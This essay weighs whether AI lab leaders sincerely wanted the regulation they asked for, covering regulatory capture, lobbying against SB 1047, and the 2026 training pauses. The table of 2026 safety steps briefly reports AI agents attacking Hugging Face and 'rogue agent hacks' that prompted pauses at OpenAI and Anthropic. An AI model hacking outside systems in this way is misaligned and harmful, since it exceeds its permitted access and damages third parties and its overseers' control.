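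The mood in Washington may have affected the kind of body leaders asked for. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began working together on Hassabis's idea for a standards body modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), according to AFP's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). FINRA is a private organization that writes and enforces rules for American brokers under a government agency's supervision. An administration that dislikes both new regulators and international ones is much more likely to accept a body of this kind. The labs hoped to launch theirs around the end of the year, but were still arguing over whether it should test models itself or leave that to others.

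Public anger may also explain why the calls returned. In April 2026, after a firebombing and before a shooting near his property that OpenAI called unrelated, Altman wrote that "the fear and anxiety about AI is justified" (Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts*). A company that needs public permission to keep building has reason to sound careful. But Altman had brought up the IAEA two months earlier, and voters' anger doesn't explain why he privately told his staff that he preferred an international agency.

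Competition therefore seems the most plausible of the six causes of the 2024 retreat, because it was already strong that summer and affected all three companies that backed away. Another serious candidate, not among the six, is SB 1047. It was the first bill close to passing that would have bound these companies, and supporting regulation in general is much easier than accepting a particular law. The companies faced both pressures at the same time, so we can't tell from their behavior that summer which mattered more.

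The change of administration best fits the timing of Altman's reversal in 2025, but here too the other causes arrived at the same time. Trump took office on 20 January 2025, DeepSeek released R1 the same day, and Altman was at the White House for Stargate the next day. A public statement by Altman against licensing from between the election and the inauguration would help separate the effect of politics from the effects of money and competition with China. His next major Senate testimony was in May, when all three gave him reason to oppose licensing.

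## Were the calls sincere?

Competition, money and politics help explain why the lab leaders changed their requests, but they don't show whether the leaders meant the original ones. The leaders probably believed that AI could cause a catastrophe, but it is less clear that they wanted the institutions they asked for. There is little evidence from before 2026 that they would give up much to reduce the danger. They also differ too much for a single answer to apply to all of them.

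### Three tests

A leader who asks for an international inspectorate can be sincere in three senses. He may believe the danger is real, he may want the inspectorate to exist, and he may be willing to lose money, time or customers for it. He can be sincere in some of these senses but not others. A factory owner can believe his waste is poisoning a river and want a law against dumping, yet keep dumping until the law passes because competitors would otherwise undercut him.

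Public speeches are weak evidence of sincerity, because a leader who was bluffing would give the same speeches. The best evidence of what leaders believed is what they said in private, or before they had an AI product to sell. Their response when legislators offer them something like an international institution indicates whether they want one, and what they have given up when no law required it indicates whether they are willing to make sacrifices.

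### Four explanations

The kindest explanation is that the leaders are worried but can't afford to slow down unless their rivals do too. Employees of the labs made this case in July 2026 in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that 1,386 of them have now signed. Every company and country, they wrote, is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI. Some invented numbers show why this can be honest:

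| | Cost to the lab | Value the leader puts on the reduced risk | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lab slows down alone | 10 | 2 | −8 |
| All labs slow down | 3 | 8 | +5 |

A leader with these numbers would refuse to slow down alone and still want a rule for everyone. But he should then support a reasonable law that binds his main rivals.

Others suspect the calls were an attempt at regulatory capture. In October 2023 Yann LeCun of Meta accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of attempting "a regulatory capture of the AI industry", as Futurism reported. He predicted that the rules they sought would leave open-source AI "regulated out of existence" and a few companies in control, according to NBC Chicago's *Google DeepMind boss hits back at Meta AI chief over ‘fearmongering' claim*. Andrew Ng argued the same month that large companies were spreading fear of extinction because they would rather not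 compete with open-source models.

The investor Marc Andreessen had made a subtler version of the charge that June, with an analogy to Prohibition. Baptists wanted to ban alcohol because they thought it was evil, and bootleggers wanted the ban because it made them rich. Andreessen thought AI had both kinds of campaigner, and he counted chief executives who would profit from a government-approved cartel as bootleggers. If the capture theory is right, the leaders should ask for rules that small firms and open-source developers can't afford to follow, and support bills that contain them.

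A third possibility is that the leaders called for a distant institution to soften or delay rules closer at hand. Gary Marcus, who testified beside Altman in May 2023, came close to saying this in *Two Years Ago Today in AI History* (2025). He pointed out that OpenAI was lobbying to weaken the EU's AI Act while Altman was telling Congress that he supported regulation. A leader with this motive would probably become less enthusiastic as a rule got closer, and would keep arguing that another level of government should write it.

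Finally, the warnings may have been publicity, as several critics said in 2023. Saying that a product is powerful enough to end the world could make it more appealing to buyers. If the warnings were publicity, they should have helped sales, and other companies with similar products should have copied them.

### What Altman wrote before OpenAI existed

Altman's 2015 blog posts are the best evidence that he believed in the danger. In *Machine intelligence, part 1*, he called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence. Blumenthal later read that line back to him in the Senate. Altman thought an engineered virus was more certain to happen, but less likely to kill everyone.

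The second post is more useful here because it contains a policy. Altman, in *Machine intelligence, part 2*, asked the US government "and all other governments" to regulate the development of superhuman AI, and said that America would need a new agency to do it. Regulators would look for groups anywhere in the world that were training such a system. Companies would periodically show regulators what their systems could do, without having to explain how they worked. Past a certain checkpoint, the rules might require companies to:

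- develop the system only on computers cut off from any network;
- have a person approve each round of self-improvement;
- let outsiders review parts of the code.

He was not very optimistic that these safeguards would stop anything except accidents.

Sam Altman's 2015 blog post on regulating AI already contained much of his 2023 testimony, including the agency, the outside reviewers and the focus on systems that did not exist yet. He had no AI company to protect or advertise when he wrote it, so regulatory capture and publicity do not easily explain the post. He thanked several people for reading drafts, including Dario Amodei ("especially Dario").

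But he also hoped that regulation would "slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys". Within a year he had helped to found a lab, which he probably counted among the good guys. He may have sincerely wanted regulation and also expected it to favor him.

### The emails in Musk's lawsuit

At about the same time, in May 2015, Altman told Musk in private that it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He proposed a new lab and added that it would obviously "aggressively support all regulation". The emails came out in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

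OpenAI's founders published nearly the same argument eight years later, when they wrote that stopping superintelligence would be too difficult and that "we have to get it right". Altman wasn't writing for the public in 2015, so the similarity is good evidence that he believed it. What he wrote then was also a promise, which OpenAI broke in its later lobbying.

In a June 2015 email, Altman suggested holding back a planned open letter on regulation until the new lab had got going. He could then release it with a message to the effect that, "now that we are doing this", he had been thinking about the constraints the world needed. He evidently meant to call for regulation, but he also saw how the call could serve the launch, so the email is hard to explain by concern alone or publicity alone.

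The OpenAI founders' fear of AI was mixed with fear of a competitor, DeepMind. Musk wrote in 2016 that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be really bad news if it won. Brockman and Sutskever later reminded him that OpenAI existed to avoid an "AGI dictatorship", and that he was worried Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's head, might create one. They were plainly frightened, but fear that the wrong person will build AGI is a reason to build it faster as well as a reason to regulate it.

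In 2017, during an argument over who should run OpenAI, Brockman and Sutskever asked Altman whether AGI was truly his primary motivation and how it connected to his political goals. They added that his stated reasons for wanting to be chief executive had changed. Six years later, the three men wrote the post calling for an international authority. The 2017 questions show that colleagues who knew Altman well had doubts about him long before he had critics in the Senate. They don't prove that he had another motive, and Brockman and Sutskever kept working with him for years.

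### The Charter's promise

OpenAI's 2018 Charter contains an unusual promise to stop competing with another project and start helping it if that project shared OpenAI's values, took safety seriously and came close to building AGI first. The typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

OpenAI's promise to stop competing with a qualifying rival looks like willingness to make a sacrifice, although OpenAI would itself decide whether a rival qualified. By 2026 the situation it covered was no longer remote, because Altman thought superintelligence might be close and Anthropic was at the frontier with a reputation for caution. Yet that October he told his staff that OpenAI could not give up ground to Anthropic. He could reply that no single project was clearly ahead, or that he didn't trust Anthropic's values. Even so, it is hard to see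 which rival would ever qualify if Anthropic didn't.

OpenAI has also changed how it describes itself. Its tax filing for 2024 drops the word "safely" from the mission statement, where it had appeared in every earlier filing, according to Fortune (2026). The principles Altman published in April 2026 deal less with AGI and more with who holds power, as heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) observed. Neither change reveals much about motive. It is easy to put "safely" in a mission statement, so both its inclusion and its removal are weak evidence.

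### What the witnesses say

Marcus is an unusually good witness because he changed his mind. In 2023 he told senators that Altman's fears seemed sincere. In 2025, days after Altman's second Senate appearance, he wrote, "I believed him at the time, but I probably shouldn't have." He now thinks Altman is brilliant at working out what people want to hear and telling them.

According to Marcus, Altman let senators think he ran OpenAI for love, with health insurance and no equity, when he held an indirect stake in the company through the start-up investor Y Combinator. Marcus adds that Altman did not mention owning the OpenAI Startup Fund. He cites two 2025 books, by the journalists Keach Hagey and Karen Hao, as further reason not to trust Altman. Hao writes that OpenAI "has become everything that it said it would not be".

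Most of this concerns Altman's honesty in general, and is a good reason to give his testimony less weight. But someone can mislead senators about his shares and still fear superintelligence. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Superintelligence* compared the 2015 posts with OpenAI's principles in 2023 and concluded that Altman was sincere and consistent, though overconfident. That judgment and Marcus's can both be right, because the first is about whether Altman believed in the danger and Marcus's is mainly about whether he wanted the rules.

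Altman's record fits quite well with the idea that he adapts his position to his audience. He asked for licensing in 2023, when senators wanted to regulate, and rejected it in 2025, when they wanted to build. Although Trump's government rejected global rules, Altman later returned to the idea of an IAEA for AI. He revived it at an international summit and repeated it in a talk to his own staff, many of whose colleagues had just signed *Pacing the Frontier*, and both audiences probably liked it.

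Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, who sat on the board that dismissed Altman, saw more of him than Marcus did. Toner has said that he repeatedly gave the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes. In 2024 they argued in The Economist that companies cannot reliably govern themselves under the pressure of profit, and that governments have to intervene. Their argument is mainly a reason not to rely on executives' good faith, and it would apply equally to a chief executive who was sincere.

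### Does the capture theory fit?

OpenAI's 2023 post proposed exempting start-ups and open-source projects below a "significant capability threshold" from licenses and audits. LeCun's prediction that open-source AI would disappear does not follow from that proposal, and a company trying to crush small competitors would be unlikely to have proposed the exemption.

But the exemption doesn't refute the capture theory. It doesn't specify a threshold, and any threshold would have to fall as algorithms improved. More importantly, small firms keep the exemption only as long as they stay behind. OpenAI's serious competitors in 2023 were the companies about to catch up, not start-ups with mediocre chatbots, and they would have needed a license just as they caught up. This may be good safety policy, since models that capable are also the dangerous ones, but it would still benefit the incumbents.

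The regulatory capture theory is less able to explain why OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft all later opposed SB 1047. The bill applied only to models costing more than $100 million, and large labs could have afforded its audits more easily than newcomers, so a company that wanted to capture its regulator might have welcomed it. Defenders of the theory can fairly answer that capture means writing the rules yourself, and the companies had not written these. But that reduces the theory to the claim that companies like the regulations they control and dislike the rest, which is true of nearly every industry.

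The accusers had interests too, though they may still have been right. Meta was giving away its models, and Andreessen's firm invests in companies that a licensing requirement might hold back.

Hassabis denied the charge within days of LeCun's post. According to NBC Chicago, he distinguished current harms, such as deepfakes, from misuse by bad actors and from the longer-term problem of controlling AGI, and said he did not want to start the conversation "on the eve of some of these dangerous things happening". This is a good answer to the suggestion that he was making the danger up. It doesn't answer LeCun's other point, about the effects of rules, because rules can entrench a few companies even if everyone who asked for them was honest.

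Anthropic has faced the same dispute since. In October 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, accused the company of regulatory capture, and the investor Reid Hoffman defended it (Nolan, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*, 2025). In August 2026 Amodei answered that Silicon Valley libertarians tend to see all regulation as capture, while people elsewhere see it as a limit on corporate power, and he thought both views were too simple (Fortune, 2026). A practical worry remains that the big labs already have the lawyers and security teams to get through a complicated certification process, while start-ups and open-source developers would find it much harder (Axios, *Behind the Curtain*, 2026).

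### Were they playing for time?

OpenAI's lobbying looks most like an attempt to delay rules, because the company criticized them in Brussels, then in California, then in Washington. The international authority was the only institution Altman never had to oppose, since it would be needed only "eventually".

This pattern does not prove intent, however, and no disclosed email or memo shows anyone proposing the international authority as a distraction. The same pattern could come from a man who supports regulation in principle but objects to every specific bill. The difference hardly matters to a legislator, because the bill loses OpenAI's support either way.

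The suspicion returned in September 2026, when the leaders all endorsed a slower pace on the same day. Members of Congress wanted to act before the midterm elections, and Senator Bernie Sanders was pushing for a compulsory pause. Berkowitz suggested that publicly putting safety first might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. OpenAI had just asked Congress for mandatory rules, but this is only weak evidence against his explanation because the company was not backing any particular bill.

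### Did fear sell?

Publicity is the weakest explanation for the calls. Microsoft and Meta were also selling AI and would have had the same reason to warn of doom if it were good marketing, but their chief executives did not join in. Satya Nadella told WIRED in June 2023 that he was not at all worried about AGI showing up, and Mark Zuckerberg had called fears of an AI takeover "hysterical" in 2016.

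By 2026, others in the industry thought the warnings were costing them money. Fortune describes a critic named Baker, who feared that Amodei's negativity was making business difficult for AI companies and asked him to present a more cheerful picture.

A reputation for caution does have commercial value, as Amodei himself says. In his November essay, he writes that many of Anthropic's recruits chose the company because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He means to shame competitors into copying the practice, and this may well work. But the talented staff Anthropic gains also make up for some of its sacrifices.

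### What the labs gave up in 2026

On 12 September Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down voluntarily. Berkowitz reported that Sacks wrote that if they didn't, their call would prove to be "just another bid for regulatory capture". Critics of the employees' statement had made a similar point in July. One of their complaints, according to The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026), was that the industry was asking Washington to stop work it could in theory stop itself.

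The labs had in fact stopped some of it by then, and Anthropic did more later.

| Step in 2026 | Reason given | Cost | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic moves about 150 product engineers to security, from April | Better security | Slower work on products | Also protects Anthropic's own secrets |
| OpenAI pauses some training, August | Its agents' attack on Hugging Face | Two weeks | Only some training, and only after the attack |
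| Anthropic pauses training of unreleased models, summer | Two incidents, one during a British government test | Several weeks | Again after the fact |
| OpenAI rules out going public this year, September | Too much safety work to do | Later access to public investors | Leaves the pace of training alone |
| Anthropic delays pretraining its next model, November | A higher standard of security and alignment | At least six weeks; more than 100 technical staff reassigned | One company |
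| Anthropic waits before using a new frontier model to improve later ones | A trial of a possible law | 14 days per model | Older models carry on with the work |

*Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) gives the details of the summer pauses. The pauses are weak evidence of sincerity because the labs may have acted partly to protect themselves, as an airline does when it grounds its planes after a crash. Both labs were reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public that summer. No outsider could have enforced either pause. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, called the pauses a good first step but told Nolan that the world needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of ad hoc decisions.

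The November delay is better evidence because no incident forced it, according to a passage by Amodei that StanislavKrym (2026) reproduces in full in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. Amodei considers six weeks "very substantial" because the American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. A lab with a three-month lead would lose half of it. The staff came from the teams that advance the frontier, including reinforcement learning and pretraining, according to Rojas (2026) in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*.

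Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. If it achieves so little because Anthropic's other research continues, it also sets the company back by less than six weeks. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called Amodei's essay a step in the right direction that didn't go far enough, and wanted a pause as soon as possible, followed by hard negotiation with China.

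The 14-day wait has drawn the harshest criticism. The mathematician Olle Häggström had earlier compared the AI race to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and thought Amodei was proposing to slow to 50. When he saw the figure of 14 days, he revised this to 85. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) assumes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Claude remain after AI starts improving itself in earnest, which would bring the total wait to 84 days.

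Even that may be too generous, because researchers can keep using the previous model while they wait, and it is only slightly worse. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, allowed for this when modelling how fast AI might improve itself. In their model, a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days, and a 60-day wait by 126. In September Amodei had hoped that slowing down might buy "an extra year or two". The 37 days from Anthropic's own rule would be between a twentieth and a tenth of that.

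Sacks's test therefore gives a mixed result. Anthropic did slow down without waiting for the government, which a company interested only in capture had no need to do. It slowed down only a little compared with the danger Amodei describes, but we would expect that, based on the table of invented numbers, from someone who won't slow down much unless his rivals do.

### The leaders one by one

Amodei has the best record of giving up commercial advantage for safety. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic had held back its first version of Claude for roughly six months because it wasn't sure how safe the model was. Claude came out in March 2023, so if he is right, Anthropic may have had a chatbot before ChatGPT and let OpenAI take the market. That would be the most expensive decision in this history. The evidence is his own account, though, and a small start-up may have had other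 reasons for not being ready.

Amodei's belief in the danger is hard to doubt, since he was reading Altman's drafts in 2015 and working on AI risks by 2016. He also co-led the team at OpenAI that built GPT-2 and GPT-3, which did a great deal to start the race. He explains such work as part of a "Race to the Top", in which a careful company shows the others that care is compatible with success. He admits that the strategy works better for the company in front, and that being in front speeds up the whole field. But this argument can justify almost any advance Anthropic makes, and he does not say what would persuade him that the company should stop.

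Dario Amodei falls in the middle of the group in how much he wanted an international institution. In 2024 his company, Anthropic, weakened California's AI safety bill, SB 1047, and then cautiously supported it. In 2026 he asked for a government veto that would apply to Anthropic's own models.

**Hassabis** has less inconsistency to explain, partly because he asked for less. He has wanted international rules throughout and never campaigned for a license that he later opposed. Semafor's *DeepMind’s Hassabis emerges as unifying voice for the AI industry* (2026) described him as free of the baggage that Altman and Amodei carry. But he can point to few sacrifices for his position. Google DeepMind had not announced a training pause when Anthropic became the second leading lab to do so, after OpenAI, at the end of August 2026. In September he replied to Amodei's essay that the direction was correct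 and the details needed "working through". Outsiders can't tell whether he wants to do more than Google will let him.

Suleyman got roughly what he asked for, a scientific panel with no powers, and there is no reason to think he didn't want it. But because the panel could not stop his company from doing anything, his request is almost no evidence of what he would have been willing to give up.

**Musk** passes the test that most of the others failed. He had feared AI for years before he sold any, and he backed SB 1047, which might have bound his own company. But he also signed a letter in March 2023 asking labs to pause, then launched a new lab that July. The emails suggest he may have done both because he feared AI but feared somebody else controlling it even more.

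Altman's sincerity is the hardest to judge because the evidence is mixed. He almost certainly believed in the danger, since he wrote about it at length in 2015, when he had little to gain. The evidence that he wanted the institution is weak, at least at the national level. A leader who was worried about AI but didn't want to fall behind would want rules that also bound his competitors. SB 1047 would have largely met that condition, because it covered Google, Meta and Anthropic as well as OpenAI, but OpenAI opposed it. By 2025 Altman also opposed federal approval.

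Altman has started to accept some sacrifices for safety. In September 2026 he said that OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an exemption from competition law before acting on safety, and that it would follow Anthropic in letting outside evaluators work inside the company, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). He also conceded that putting safety first would require sacrifices, but said they would be worth making to maintain confidence that American companies were developing AI responsibly, as Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development* (2026) reported. That reason is sensible, but it concerns public confidence and would apply even to a chief executive who thought the danger was exaggerated.
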